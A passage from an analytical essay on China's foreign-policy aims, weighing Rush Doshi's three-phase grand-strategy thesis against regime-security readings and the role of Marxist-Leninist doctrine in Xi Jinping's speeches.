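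Mastro finds the account of blunting and building well argued but sees no proof that Chinese leaders planned the whole sequence. They said that their approach would change as American power changed, but not that it would change to building. She suspects that they wanted enough power to be free to decide later how to use it, and compares this to Deng's maxim about crossing a river by feeling for the stones.

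Doshi partly answers this objection, because he does not claim that anyone planned all three phases in 1989. He argues that the Party adopted each strategy after a shock, while keeping the aim of restoring China to what its leaders consider its rightful place. This is more believable than Pillsbury's hundred-year marathon, but it also makes the future less certain, because leaders who adjust their strategy as they go may stop at regional primacy.

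China's record of founding institutions also does not fit the phases neatly. Mastro points out that Beijing helped create a forum with African states in 2000, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation in 2001 and a forum with Arab states in 2004, all before the building phase was supposed to start. Doshi replies that it did not give these bodies the formal structure of the later infrastructure bank. The distinction is fair, but it gives him some freedom to decide what counts as building. The bank also did not go entirely to plan, since the rush of countries to join it caught China by surprise, according to The Maritime Executive.

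Others who believe in a Chinese grand strategy date it differently. An essay in China Leadership Monitor describes a "new grand strategy" and cites Xi's assessments of the outside world and the five-year plan the Party outlined in October 2020 as important clues to it. The latest turning point was probably not very sharp, since two careful readers of Party texts place it three years apart.

Mattis is otherwise persuaded by Doshi, but regrets that he leaves out the Party's vicious internal politics, which sceptics cite as a reason to doubt that the Party could follow any strategy for decades. Mattis thinks these fights are mostly about who holds power and that the Party's aims survive them.

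### What "hide and bide" meant

"Hide capabilities and bide time" translates the Chinese phrase *taoguang yanghui*. The English sounds like a threat because biding one's time usually means waiting to act. Doshi compares the phrase with the idiom "sleep on brushwood and taste gall", which refers to an ancient king who endured humiliation until he could destroy the rival who had defeated him.

Junyang Hu thinks the comparison is wrong. China in the early 1990s was very poor, with an economy about 6% the size of America's, and Deng told a former UN secretary-general that it would not lead the developing countries because growth at home came first. Hu reads the phrase as roughly "keep a low profile and get on with the work". He adds that the term has no official explanation, so dictionary definitions cannot establish what it means.

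Doshi's better evidence is his finding that leaders explicitly tied the phrase to the "international balance of forces", which he reads as a polite term for American power relative to China's. If so, the low profile was conditional rather than a permanent principle, and Beijing would drop it once the balance improved. This does not show how far Beijing meant to go afterwards. A government that kept quiet only because it was weak might later want no more than Taiwan and its own way in the South China Sea.

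### Regional evidence for a global claim

Doshi's best-supported phases, blunting and building, provide the least evidence that Beijing seeks global hegemony. A government afraid for its survival would pursue blunting, and building suggests that Beijing wants regional primacy. The claim about global hegemony depends on the expansion phase, which had been under way for only about four years when he published.

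Paul (2021), in *What Biden's Top China Theorist Gets Wrong*, accepts the general framework but finds the evidence for this phase thin. Doshi cites Xi's talk of moving closer to the centre of the world stage and Chinese scholars who want their country to approach or surpass the United States. Paul answers that none of this shows that China wants to be the sole superpower. Mastro thinks that much of what China does around the world serves its regional goals. She also points out that China often shirks global leadership and still rejects alliances and military interventions overseas. Doshi himself expects China's military presence abroad to be far lighter than America's.

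He replies that Xi's speeches describe aims well beyond Taiwan or Asia, such as leadership in global institutions and new technologies, and a military able to act in most regions. He also quotes Lee Kuan Yew, the founder of modern Singapore, who asked how China's leaders could "not aspire to be number one in Asia, and in time the world". Lee knew those leaders personally, but much of his reasoning was about China's size and talent. He also thought China might accept sharing the century with the United States as an equal, which would not be hegemony.

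Mattis thinks Doshi understates Beijing's early ambitions. He points to its attempt to alter the Universal Declaration of Human Rights before a world conference in Vienna in 1993. The target was global, but this was four years after Tiananmen, and a Party that feared foreign criticism of its rule would also have had reason to try.

### Design or reaction

Paul also argues that Doshi pays too little attention to how American dominance looks from Beijing. The United States has allies and bases close to China's coast, and China has nothing comparable near America's. Doshi recommends that Washington obstruct Chinese-led institutions, and Paul replies that Beijing built them because it feared this kind of obstruction.

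Doshi accepts that Beijing reacts to the United States, since in his account American actions or troubles trigger every phase, but he claims that the reactions follow a pattern and are cumulative. The two sides may also misread each other badly. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint and the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Anyone who studied only the Chinese team's next move could have mistaken it for unprovoked aggression.

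The trade war of 2025 shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. Ratner (2026), in *The Fault Lines in China's Power*, writes that Beijing had spent years finding out where it could squeeze Washington hardest and then building the means to do so, which suggests a deliberate plan. But Doshi himself says in a Fresh Air radio interview, *As Trump meets with Xi* (2026), that Trump's tariffs "pushed China into a corner" and left Xi no choice but to restrict rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Beijing could have prepared these restrictions for years and still have imposed them only in response to the tariffs.

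The October 2025 version of the restrictions went further. Doshi says it required a Chinese licence for goods sold anywhere in the world if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, and that Beijing modelled the rule on American financial sanctions. The rule is some of the better evidence that Beijing wants the kind of worldwide control he associates with a hegemon. But after Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, that same month, Beijing suspended the rule for a year, so it may have wanted a bargaining chip more than a permanent system.

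### What Doshi has argued since

Apart from his 2026 letter on Kang and colleagues' method, Doshi's recent writing has focused more on China's power than its aims. In 2025 he and Kurt Campbell, a former deputy secretary of state, published "Underestimating China" in *Foreign Affairs*. According to E-International Relations' *Rethinking the China Challenge* (2025), they argued that larger states can turn their size into military and technological advantages, and that the United States can match China only by pooling its strength with allies. Scobell and He call the essay a timely corrective to the "peak China" thesis, but include it among the work they criticise for neglecting intentions.

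In *Balancing a Bigger China*, Doshi says China has twice the manufacturing capacity of the United States and, after adjusting for prices, an economy 25 to 30% larger. He accepts that China has an ageing population, heavy debts and stalled productivity, but thinks it can still become more formidable even if its economy slows. He writes that demographic decline may not matter much for another ten to fifteen years. Together with its partners, the United States would have more than twice China's output and defence spending. These figures don't show what Beijing wants, but they affect how much its aims matter.

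On Fresh Air, he said that China wants to win the next industrial revolution, in AI, robotics and quantum technology, to gain power as well as wealth, because it believes that earlier industrial revolutions made Britain and then the United States world powers.

Trump's second term tests Doshi's theory. If Beijing expands when America seems to be in retreat, it should have expanded quickly after January 2025, as Washington quarrelled with its allies. *China Is Squandering a Golden Opportunity* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay reposted by QOSHE, reports that Chinese strategists and diplomats have found it hard to exploit the opportunity. This counts against the theory only if they had little desire to do so. If they tried and failed, Doshi could still be right about their aims.

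## The argument that Beijing acts mainly to protect Party rule

Many specialists on Chinese politics broadly agree that the Party's leaders worry mainly about losing power at home. Such leaders would have less reason than Doshi's strategists to exploit America's quarrels with its allies. Daniel Tobin, a US defence analyst who disagrees with these specialists, called this the "incumbent scholarly view" in his 2020 testimony to a congressional commission, published by CSIS as *How Xi Jinping's "New Era" Should Have Ended U.S. Debate*.

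### How fear at home becomes foreign policy

The Party's leaders have seen governments like theirs fall. In 1989 protesters in Tiananmen Square put up a replica of the Statue of Liberty, and within months communist governments were collapsing across Central and Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union broke up two years later. In a speech in early 2013, Xi asked why the Soviet party had fallen apart and answered that "in the ideological domain competition is fierce". Greer quotes this translation in *Xi Jinping's New Era Should Have Ended U.S. Debate*, a podcast conversation with Peter Mattis.

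Chinese officials also saw Western involvement in the "colour revolutions", the mass protests that brought down governments in Georgia in 2003, Ukraine in 2004 and Kyrgyzstan in 2005. According to *China's Threat to Global Democracy* (Beckley and Brands, 2022), Xi privately told Barack Obama and Joe Biden soon after the Arab uprisings of 2011 that China was a target too. The paper also quotes Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, warning colleagues in 1998 that Washington wanted to change China's socialist system, whether through "containment" or "engagement".

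Leaders who think mostly about their own survival still have to care about American broadcasts, tariffs and warships, because foreigners can endanger the Party. They can give its opponents money, a platform or an example to copy, and they can cut off trade that pays for jobs and the police. A government that has taught its people national pride may also look weak if it publicly gives way to a foreign power.

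In April 2014 Xi set out a "comprehensive national security" concept covering eleven fields, from military security to ecology. He made political security, which means above all the Party's hold on power, the foundation of the rest. The National Security Law of 2015 likewise defines security as the relative absence of threats to a list of interests, beginning with the state's power to govern. Beckley and Brands conclude that trade, diplomacy and military modernisation now all serve the goal of keeping the Party in power. That may go too far, because a document about threats will usually put survival first in any country, and it does not show how much the leaders want other things.

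The concept also favours prevention. Drawing on work by the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens, Beckley and Brands write that Chinese documents compare unrest to tumours and rival ideologies to infectious diseases, which justifies "treating" people before they show symptoms. In Xinjiang the authorities have locked up more than a million Uyghurs without trial. Prevention makes the list of possible enemies much longer by adding people who have done nothing yet.

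China's published budgets for domestic security have exceeded its published defence budgets since about 2010. Analysts often cite this as proof that the Party fears its own people more than it fears foreign armies. But the domestic figure includes ordinary police work, courts and prisons, and the defence figure leaves out some military spending. A government with global ambitions would also need to police 1.4 billion people, so the comparison is weak evidence that Beijing acts mainly to protect Party rule.

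### Caution, cooperation and aggression

The Party's fear of losing power can lead it to act in very different ways. Weiss and Wallace (2021), in *Domestic Politics, China's Rise, and the Future of the Liberal International Order*, try to predict how it will act. They argue that since Mao's death the Party has based its claim to rule on nationalism, economic growth and public safety. They call an issue "central" if it closely affects one of these, and "heterogeneous" if people and institutions inside China disagree about it.

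| | Little disagreement inside China | Much disagreement inside China |
|---|---|---|
| Central to Party rule | Taiwan: Beijing insists, and foreign pressure tends to backfire | Climate, trade, internet control: deals are possible, but Beijing must compensate the losers and compliance is patchy |
| Peripheral | UN peacekeeping: Beijing is fairly flexible | Limits on missile exports: Beijing cooperates, and Chinese exporters undermine it |

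Climate policy is the argument's best example of cooperation. At the Copenhagen summit in 2009, China resisted limits on carbon emissions, which it thought would slow growth. Meanwhile, the US embassy was publishing hourly readings of Beijing's air over Chinese officials' objections. In October 2010 its account described the air as "crazy bad", a label programmers had written as a joke for readings beyond the scale. A year later, a property developer with over 16 million followers asked them whether the government should monitor fine particles. More than 90% of about 40,000 respondents said yes, and within days Premier Wen Jiabao conceded that monitoring had to improve. Burning coal produces both smog and carbon dioxide, so a government that now feared public anger about smog had a reason to cut both. In 2014 Xi and Obama announced emissions targets together. When the economy slowed in 2018,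 Beijing loosened its pollution rules.

Fear has also made Beijing cautious. In APARC's *A World Safe for Autocracy*, an account of a Stanford seminar, Jessica Chen Weiss explains that China has limited its support for Russia's war in Ukraine because it cares more about avoiding secondary sanctions, which punish third parties for dealing with a sanctioned country, than about solidarity with another autocracy. Beijing has also compromised on some borders when it wanted neighbours' help in controlling minorities.

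Concern for Party rule has often led to aggression towards Taiwan. China staged live-fire missile exercises in 1995 after Lee Teng-hui, the island's president, spoke at Cornell University. Chinese leaders widely believe that they would lose power if they let Taiwan become independent, and Weiss and Wallace quote the political scientist Susan Shirk's remark that such a belief "creates its own reality", whatever the public really thinks. Weiss's survey experiments suggest that leaders can make tough but vague threats and still back down, although people disapprove if the action that follows is not tough enough.

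A theory that allows for caution, cooperation and aggression could easily explain anything. Weiss and Wallace's theory avoids this problem only if analysts decide which issues are central before seeing what Beijing does. That is difficult because Chinese interest groups also argue about which issues are central. During China's negotiations to join the World Trade Organization, telecoms officials warned that foreign internet firms would steal economic information, spread propaganda and help dissidents. The officials mainly wanted protection from competition, and their warnings helped them get it. A historian reading those warnings could easily conclude that fear for the regime had driven the policy.

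### What the main versions predict

In *Is China a Status Quo Power?* (2003), Alastair Iain Johnston of Harvard examined China's conduct and mostly set aside its motives. He asked whether China joined international institutions, followed their rules, tried to defeat their purpose from inside, and wanted and worked for a radical redistribution of power. On some of these indicators, he found China closer to a status quo power than its critics claimed. But China was much weaker in 2003, and some of its restraint may have come from a lack of means.

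Johnston's later argument, in *China in a World of Orders* (2019), depends less on the date. He argues that there are separate international orders for trade, human rights, military affairs, the environment and information, rather than a single order to accept or overthrow. China supports some, opposes others and partly supports the rest. For example, it defends the authority of the UN Security Council and resists liberal ideas of human rights. The United States is selective too, as Johnston argued in a lecture (China and the World Program, *CWP's Iain Johnston gives lecture at NUS*, 2023). His account implies that China's record should remain mixed as China grows. If Beijing turned against most of these orders at once, that would cast serious doubt on his account.

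One can agree with all of this and still reject the regime-security reading, because Johnston's evidence supports it only if Beijing mainly resists the international orders that threaten Party rule. Beijing's resistance on human rights fits that pattern very well, but its rejection of the 2016 ruling against its South China Sea claims fits only if one counts wounded national pride as a threat to the Party.

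In *A World Safe for Autocracy*, Weiss (2019) describes Chinese foreign policy as a "defensive effort" to keep the Party in power. In her view, Beijing wants a world where autocracies are safe, a smaller aim than making other countries autocratic. She would expect it to weaken rules that let outsiders judge how a government treats its citizens, and to work with governments of every political type. A major campaign to install one-party rule in a distant democracy would be evidence against her view. Even the smaller aim would affect people far from China, because dissidents elsewhere rely on the rules that Beijing wants to weaken.

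In *China's Search for Security* (2012), Andrew Nathan and Andrew Scobell explain China's foreign policy mainly by its vulnerability. They group the threats Beijing sees into four rings: the territory China governs or claims, its immediate neighbours, the surrounding regions, and everywhere else. If they are right, Beijing should put most of its effort into the inner rings, and its involvement further out should depend on where its trade and citizens are. A large military commitment in a region where China had little at stake would be hard to explain on their account.

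Scobell (2020) identifies an aim beyond survival, telling a US congressional commission that the "overarching end state" of Beijing's grand strategy is national rejuvenation. A vulnerable government can still be very ambitious, and its vulnerability may affect how it pursues its goal more than which goal it chooses.

Newer versions of the argument place more emphasis on the security dilemma. Chan calls China a "defensive aggressor" because its efforts to protect itself alarm others. About a fifth of China's output comes from exports, and it imports more crude oil and coal than any other country, so even a government interested only in stability at home will try to influence distant markets and sea routes. Chan also describes a "wedge strategy", in which Beijing presents itself as the predictable power to separate Washington from its allies, though a country seeking regional primacy would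 do the same.

In a 2022 article summarised in the Fairbank Center's *Foreign Relations and Security*, Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai describe a similar spiral in business. The Party demands more political loyalty from Chinese companies and involves itself more deeply in running them, which leads foreign governments to distrust and restrict those companies. Beijing then feels less secure and tightens its control again.

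### Every government wants to stay in power

Mattis, who defended the idea of a long-term plan in his review of Doshi's book, and Jonah Reisboard argue against the regime-security reading in Statecraft & Strategy's *The CCP's Pursuit of Global Power* (2026). They distinguish politics, how a party stays in power, from policy, how it governs. Every party does both, in democracies and dictatorships, so knowing that a party wants to stay in power does little to help us predict what it will do with that power. Greer had made the same point to Mattis, arguing that nobody would say George W. Bush or Barack Obama cared only about winning the next election.

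Mattis and Reisboard add that the Party faces no existential threat day to day. Most unrest is small and local. They date the last politically threatening wave of unrest to November 2022, when ten people died in a fire in a locked-down apartment building in Urumqi and protests against COVID restrictions spread to 39 cities. Surveys show approval of the Party at around 80%. Mattis and Reisboard do not trust these surveys to measure real support, but infer that most people do not want to actively oppose the Party.

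Leaders who do not face an emergency every day have time to pursue a programme. Mattis and Reisboard see such a programme in the five-year plans, the investment in AI, biotechnology and robotics, and electricity production more than double America's. They also think the Party has had global ambitions from the start. Mao wanted China to become the world's largest steel producer, not just Asia's. Hu Jintao, whom they consider a rather lethargic leader, still gave the PLA "New Historic Missions" and put $6.5 billion into spreading propaganda abroad. They conclude that the Party's objectives have "no clear boundary or limits".

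The distinction between politics and policy is sound, and it refutes any claim that the Party wants only survival. The evidence about threats is weaker. Mattis and Reisboard cite Freedom House, an American democracy organisation, for "only a few hundred protests" in the past year. But Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* counted 5,343 in 2025, 44% more than the year before. *China Dissent Monitor 2026* counted 846 in the second quarter of 2026 alone. This was 45% fewer than a year earlier, but heavier censorship probably accounts for much of the fall.

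The mistake does not ruin their argument, because most of these protesters want wages they are owed or fairer treatment from a property company, not a new government. But it is hard to tell how many people would like a new government, since the Party does not tolerate protests against its leadership (UK Home Office, *Country policy and information note*, 2026). East Germany's rulers also faced little open opposition until the year they fell.

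Leaders can feel safe in the short term and still plan around the danger of losing power, which is roughly the outlook Scobell and He describe. If the Party had, hypothetically, a 2% chance of losing power in any given year, its chance of losing power at some point in the 23 years to 2049 would be 1 − 0.98²³, or about 37%.

Having a programme also does not show that a government's aims are unlimited. A government can want the world's largest steel industry and electricity supply without wanting to rule anyone else. Evidence of unlimited aims would have to concern what it wants from other countries, and building power stations reveals very little about that.

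Mattis and Reisboard's point about what regime security includes is harder to rebut. If nationalism and growth keep the Party in power, almost any success abroad can count as protecting the regime. Tobin argues that the Party wants its system to be "covered in glory" as well as secure. Greer thinks it wants to be so successful that Chinese citizens would laugh at the idea that they would be better off in a democracy. Leaders who want this want both security and glory, and might not be able to say which matters more to them.

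Cases in which the Party's survival and China's prestige conflict would be the most informative. If Beijing accepted a humiliating retreat abroad to keep the peace at home, that would suggest survival came first, while knowingly risking serious unrest for prestige would suggest the opposite. Clear examples are rare, partly because patriotic education has made humiliation abroad a danger to the Party at home.

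### Whether a frightened regime can feel safe

Even if the Party's survival comes first, this may not be reassuring. Beckley and Brands argue that an autocracy can never be sure of its people, because they have not freely consented to its rule and successful democracies show them an alternative. Autocracies also tend to fall in waves, as one uprising inspires the next. Xi therefore has reason to want other autocrats to survive, democracies to function badly and critics abroad to keep quiet. Beckley and Brands quote Nathan and Scobell, who say Taiwan poses a problem for China by "simply being what it is", a prosperous and democratic Chinese society. The problem would remain even if Taipei promised never to declare independence.

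Beckley and Brands think Beijing already acts on this logic. Chinese companies were selling and operating surveillance systems in more than eighty countries by 2020. When Belarus forced down an airliner in 2021 to seize a dissident, China used its position in the UN's civil aviation body to shield the Belarusian government from censure. After Australia asked for an international inquiry into the origins of COVID-19, China put steep tariffs on most of Australia's major exports. If free societies threaten the Party merely by existing, no buffer zone can protect it, and its search for security has no natural stopping point short of global hegemony.

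Weiss replies that China's strategy "doesn't hinge on defeating democracy around the world", according to APARC. Beijing wants a less threatening ideological environment, but it also wants growth and access to foreign markets, many of them in democracies. In The China Project's *Making the world safe for autocracy*, she warns against exaggerating China's part in the global retreat from democracy and overlooking domestic causes.

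The Party's history supports her view. By Beckley and Brands's count, autocracies outnumbered democracies two to one in 1989, and twenty years later there were 100 democracies and 78 autocracies. The Party survived this shift largely through economic growth, censorship and repression at home, which take fewer resources than undermining a hundred foreign governments. Some democracies also threaten it more than others. A well-run Taiwan is more dangerous to the Party than a well-run Denmark, because Taiwan's people share a language and much of their history with China's citizens.

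Much of Beijing's activity abroad also has a narrow purpose. Mattis told Greer that the messaging app WeChat censors Chinese-language news for users overseas, and that officials have pressed companies doing business in China to stop advertising in independent Chinese-language media in countries such as Canada and the United States. Hong Kong's 2020 national security law covers acts by anyone, anywhere. These measures harm people far outside China, but they are mostly meant to silence criticism of the Party and would do little to help Beijing govern other countries. The tariffs on Australia are more worrying because they punished a whole country for a request its government made.

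Weiss hopes for a détente in which each side stops interfering in the other's society. Jiang's 1998 warning suggests that such a promise would be hard to make believable, since he saw a plot even in friendly American policies. Yet China under Jiang joined the World Trade Organization three years later, so its leaders could live with a fear they never lost. But most of the reasons Weiss gives for Beijing's restraint are costs, such as sanctions and lost markets, which would shrink as China grew stronger. They might almost disappear if AI gave China a decisive advantage, leaving a government that was still afraid with much less reason to hold back.

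## Marxist-Leninist doctrine in Xi Jinping's speeches

The Party's leaders may have a reason besides fear to want influence abroad. Their official doctrine, Marxism-Leninism, predicts that socialism will replace capitalism everywhere. If Xi believes this and acts on it, his aims have no geographical limit. But he could also repeat the doctrine for years mainly to keep his officials in line.

### What the doctrine claims

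Historical materialism, Marx's theory of history, holds that the way people produce goods shapes their politics and culture, and that each system of production eventually outgrows its institutions and gives way to another. Under capitalism, large numbers of people work together to make things, but private owners control the factories and keep the profits. Marx thought this contradiction would bring capitalism down and lead to socialism and finally to communism, a society without classes.

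Lenin argued that workers would not reach communism on their own and needed a disciplined party that understood the theory to lead them. The Chinese Communist Party claims this role, and if it alone understands where history is going, it has a reason to rule without rivals.

The Party's constitution makes communism its ultimate goal but puts China in the "primary stage" of socialism, which allows for private companies and billionaires. In *Issues Concerning Socialism with Chinese Characteristics*, the official English text of a 2013 speech, Xi quotes Deng Xiaoping's estimate that building socialism could take a dozen generations or even several dozen, and remarks that only about seventy generations separate Confucius from the present. At 25 years a generation, a dozen generations would be 300 years.

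### The main texts

| Date and occasion | Audience | Publication | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January 2013, study session | New members of the Central Committee, in private | Short extract in a book of Xi's speeches; much longer version in *Qiushi* in 2019 | Capitalism will die out, after a long struggle |
| 18 October 2017, congress report | Party congress | Same month | Chinese socialism gives other countries a "new option" |
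| 4 May 2018, Marx's 200th birthday | Gathering in the Great Hall of the People | Reported the same day | The Party was right to choose Marxism |
| November 2021, resolution on Party history | The whole Party | Same month | China's success has helped socialism in its worldwide contest with capitalism |
| 16 October 2022, congress report | Party congress | Same month | China has pioneered its own "Chinese-style modernisation" |
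| February 2023, speech on that congress | Provincial and ministerial officials | Parts at the time; a fuller version in December 2024 | A country can become modern without becoming Western |
| 1 July 2026, the Party's 105th anniversary | Ceremony in Beijing | *Qiushi*, 16 July 2026 | China's rapid industrialisation is a pathway for developing countries |

Party theorists rank the 2013 speech very highly. A tenth-anniversary essay, translated on the website Marxism Research Network, calls it a foundational work of Xi Jinping Thought. In Tanner Greer's translation of the *Qiushi* version, which appeared in Palladium's *Xi Jinping in Translation* (2019), Xi tells officials to build a socialism superior to capitalism and prepare for a future in which "we will win the initiative and have the dominant position". Tobin quoted this passage in his 2020 testimony as evidence of Beijing's ambitions.

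The official English translation is milder than Greer's, saying that China will "win the competitive edge". The Chinese word is *youshi*, which usually means "advantage". Xi uses the same word elsewhere in the speech for the West's lead in technology and military power, which Greer translates as "long-term advantages" and the official translators render as Western countries "will dominate". Greer thus uses the stronger word for China, while the official translators use it for the West, so an argument about world domination should not depend on either translation. Greer warns that outsiders do not know what changed in the text between 2013 and 2019.

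### The case for universal ambition

Tobin writes in his CSIS paper that for decades after the Soviet collapse, Beijing said only that socialism suited China's own conditions. In 2017 Xi told the Party congress that Chinese socialism was "blazing a new trail" for other developing countries, and that it offered an option to those who wanted to develop quickly and stay independent. Tobin takes this as a claim to have found a rival to liberal democracy and capitalism, which fits his view that Beijing wants glory for its system as well as security.

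Some pointed out that Beijing was not exporting its model, but Tobin replied in 2020 that it was too early to tell. The Party had set many of its modernisation goals in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and anyone who judged its progress in 1993 would have badly underestimated it. This is a fair warning, though the claim becomes harder to test if it is always too early to judge.

The Asan Forum article extends the argument to later texts, including the 2021 resolution, in which the Central Committee wrote that the Party's success had "significantly shifted" the worldwide contest between socialism and capitalism in socialism's favour. The article takes this to mean that the two systems had already changed places. The resolution does not go that far, since the contest could shift in socialism's favour while capitalism remained ahead.

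In 2017 Xi also set the goal of making China "a global leader" in national strength and international influence by the middle of the century. The Asan Forum concedes that the official English is more aggressive than the Chinese, which means roughly a country with leading strength and influence. But it doubts that a country already ranking itself second would work for decades only to remain second. This is a good argument that Xi wants China to be first, but it does not show what he would then demand of other countries.

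Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, goes further in *The World According to Xi Jinping*, an essay written before the 2022 congress, arguing that under Xi "ideology drives policy more often than the other way around". He says Xi has tightened Leninist control over politics, brought Marxist ideas back into economic policy and made foreign policy more nationalist. According to Rudd, Xi expects China to win because he believes that the laws of history favour it and that America is in structural decline. Rudd links this belief to actions such as China's efforts to remove references to universal human rights from UN resolutions.

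Rudd thinks Xi means what he says about Marx. According to Noema's *The Red Threads Of Xi's China*, Rudd's later book portrays Xi as a true believer, guided by what he takes to be objective scientific truths. Greer similarly concludes that Xi sees himself as leading a system distinct from the capitalist world. He notes the almost religious language of the 2013 speech, in which Xi calls for faith, devotion and sacrifice.

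### The case that the doctrine is for use at home

Greer's translation also supports a more domestic reading. Xi complains in the speech that some comrades think communism is an illusion, and he links weak conviction to hedonism and selfishness. He judges officials' commitment to communism by whether they work hard, stay honest and put hardship before enjoyment, not by whether they have helped foreign communists. Much of the rest of the speech is about how the Party should remember Mao, because Xi thinks the Soviet party helped to destroy itself by repudiating Lenin and Stalin.

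Rudd also gives this motive some weight. In China Books Review's *Kevin Rudd on What Xi Jinping Thinks* (2024), he says the fall of the Soviet party "deeply traumatized" Xi, and that ideology is part of how Xi tries to hold China together.

John Fitzgerald, an Australian historian of China, thinks Rudd gives ideology too much credit. In *Does Xi's ideology matter?* (2024), he argues that Xi's doctrinal speeches signal to officials where policy is going but do not cause it. Officials understand from the Marxist vocabulary that an order is not open to question, however unrealistic it seems. Some forty million officials must study Xi Jinping Thought on an app that records their progress. Fitzgerald calls the result "party nationalism", in which the Party treats its own security as China's and will defend it abroad if necessary. He also cites a 2009 American diplomatic record in which a former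 roommate of Xi's described him as "supremely pragmatic" and driven by ambition and self-protection, though this is only one acquaintance's opinion from before Xi took power.

Fitzgerald's distinction between following doctrine and using it to announce decisions matters less for short-term forecasts than he suggests. If the speeches are a reliable guide to what officials will do next, a foreign government can use them whether or not the doctrine is the cause. The distinction matters more when circumstances change, because a leader who follows doctrine would keep to it when it became inconvenient, while one who uses it to announce decisions would rewrite it.

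Xi also stresses that his socialism is Chinese. In 2013 he retold an old story about a boy who went to the city of Handan to learn how its people walked, forgot his own way of walking and had to crawl home. Xi used the story to argue that China should not copy the West, but the same argument applies equally to other countries copying China. In the same speech he said that each country's people should choose their own path. Ten years later he told provincial officials that China had never intended to export its model, although some developing countries would inevitably use it as a reference.

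Xi's targets in these texts also suggest a focus on China, since those for 2035 and 2049 concern the country's wealth, strength and standing. He gives no date for the worldwide victory of socialism and assigns nobody the job of bringing it about.

Xi may make universal claims because the Party needs them for its authority at home. The Party says it deserves to rule because it understands the laws of history, and such laws should hold outside China too. The Soviet collapse cast serious doubt on this claim, since Marx's theory had apparently failed in the first country to try it. Praise from abroad helps to restore the claim's credibility. When Xi says that Africans or Latin Americans can learn from China, he is also telling Chinese officials that they backed the right theory. Leaders concerned only with survival would therefore be nearly as likely to make such claims as leaders with global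 aims, so the claims are weak evidence for either reading over the other.

Xi's July 2026 speech suited both purposes. Moritsugu's *Xi touts China's rapid industrialization as model for developing nations* (2026), an Associated Press report, led with the offer of a pathway to other countries, while Xinhua's *Xi urges CPC to realize missions in new era* (2026) led with his call for Party members to "stay firm in convictions".

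### Mao's revolutions and Xi's customers

China once tried to spread revolution. The American Interest's *The China Dream* (2019) describes how it supported insurgencies against American "imperialism" for years. In 1968 Burmese communists whom Beijing had armed and trained crossed the border from China and seized territory. From 1969 to 1981 the Voice of the Malayan Revolution, a radio station in southern China, broadcast appeals to overthrow the governments of Malaysia and Singapore. In 1978 Lee Kuan Yew asked Deng to stop such broadcasts.

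China is far richer now and could fund many more guerrillas than Mao did, so a lack of means does not explain its restraint. Even The Asan Forum, which finds very large ambitions in Xi's texts, does not predict that he will copy Stalin and install communist dictatorships abroad. It predicts that other countries will adopt parts of the Chinese system because China's economic success impresses them. That could give Beijing a lot of influence, but it would fall far short of global hegemony, which requires the power to enforce rules on unwilling countries.

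Beijing does offer other governments help with staying in power. Rudd lists surveillance technology, police training and intelligence cooperation, and names Ecuador, Uzbekistan and Zimbabwe among the recipients. These sales can seriously harm people who oppose their governments. But neither the governments that want surveillance cameras nor the Chinese companies that sell them need to believe in Marxism.

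Training foreign political parties comes closer to exporting doctrine. The Party helped pay for a leadership school in Tanzania that opened in 2022 for six parties then governing countries in eastern and southern Africa. Axios reported in 2023 that Chinese teachers there taught that a ruling party should stand above the government and the courts. This teaching follows Lenin's idea of how to organise power but includes little of Marx's thinking about its purpose. Because the six parties were in office, Beijing was also building relationships with people who could sign contracts.

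### Telling a believer from a cynic

Outsiders are unlikely to settle what Xi believes by asking people who know him. Australian Book Review's *The red thread* (2024) notes that he gives no interviews and that his lieutenants do not leak to reporters. His speeches help little, because a believer and a cynic would both praise Marx, warn officials about the Soviet Union and predict the end of capitalism. The 2013 speech is not necessarily more candid for being private, because a leader who used doctrine to discipline officials would use it most when he was alone with them.

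Policies that require a sacrifice are better evidence of Xi's beliefs than his speeches are. Rudd expects Xi's tighter control of private business to slow China's growth, and a leader who accepts slower growth for the sake of socialism probably believes in it. But a cynic who feared rich and independent businessmen would also tighten control over them. Welfare spending is a better test, because it costs the state a lot of money and gives the Party little extra control.

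In *Authors' Response*, a reply to reviewers of their book, Steve Tsang and Olivia Cheung, who study Xi's thought at SOAS University of London, apply that test. They find that Xi has done little to reform the welfare system while the state has spent heavily on new technologies. They write that he could use a revitalised Leninist party to carry out socialist policies, but "falls far short of doing so". This is fairly strong evidence that Xi is not deeply committed to Marx's economics, though he could still sincerely believe in Lenin's kind of party.

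Beijing's record abroad suggests that it does not always favour socialists when doing so would hurt its other interests. In 2005, before Xi took power, China supplied arms to the Nepalese king's government while Maoist rebels were trying to overthrow him. Xi has kept up warm relations with the Gulf monarchies while quarrelling over islands with communist-ruled Vietnam. According to Tsang and Cheung, he reassures autocrats in poorer countries that China supports their right to govern however they wish.

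Friendship with non-socialist rulers does not by itself prove that Xi is cynical about doctrine. Mao received Richard Nixon in 1972 and kept helping communist guerrillas in South-East Asia. Xi also courts non-socialist rulers, but he does not aid guerrillas. He might still believe that socialism will eventually prevail without his help, but then other countries have little to fear from that belief in the meantime. It would be much more worrying if Beijing abandoned a useful monarch to help a socialist opposition, or made its loans conditional on one-party rule.

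Even if Xi is cynical about Marx, nationalism could still give him enormous ambitions. Tsang and Cheung see little socialism in his policies, yet they think he wants to transform the liberal international order from within by 2049 or 2050. In their account, he wants to recreate *tianxia*, "all under heaven", the traditional idea of a world with China at its centre, rather than take over America's role in the present system. They also conclude that he cares more about keeping power than about achieving this, so he might put it off if pursuing it endangered his rule.

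## The "community of common destiny" and China's proposals for world order

Much of the disagreement about the world order Xi wants is over what "community of common destiny" means. Beijing says it is a world in which very different countries live together in peace, but Steve Tsang thinks it is a world that China leads.

### From Taiwan to the United Nations

Xi inherited the phrase from his predecessor, Hu Jintao. Hu told the 2007 Party congress that the people of mainland China and Taiwan shared a common destiny, meaning that they belonged in one country. In his last congress report, in November 2012, he extended the idea to all of humanity, but meant only that a country pursuing its own interests should accommodate the legitimate concerns of others.

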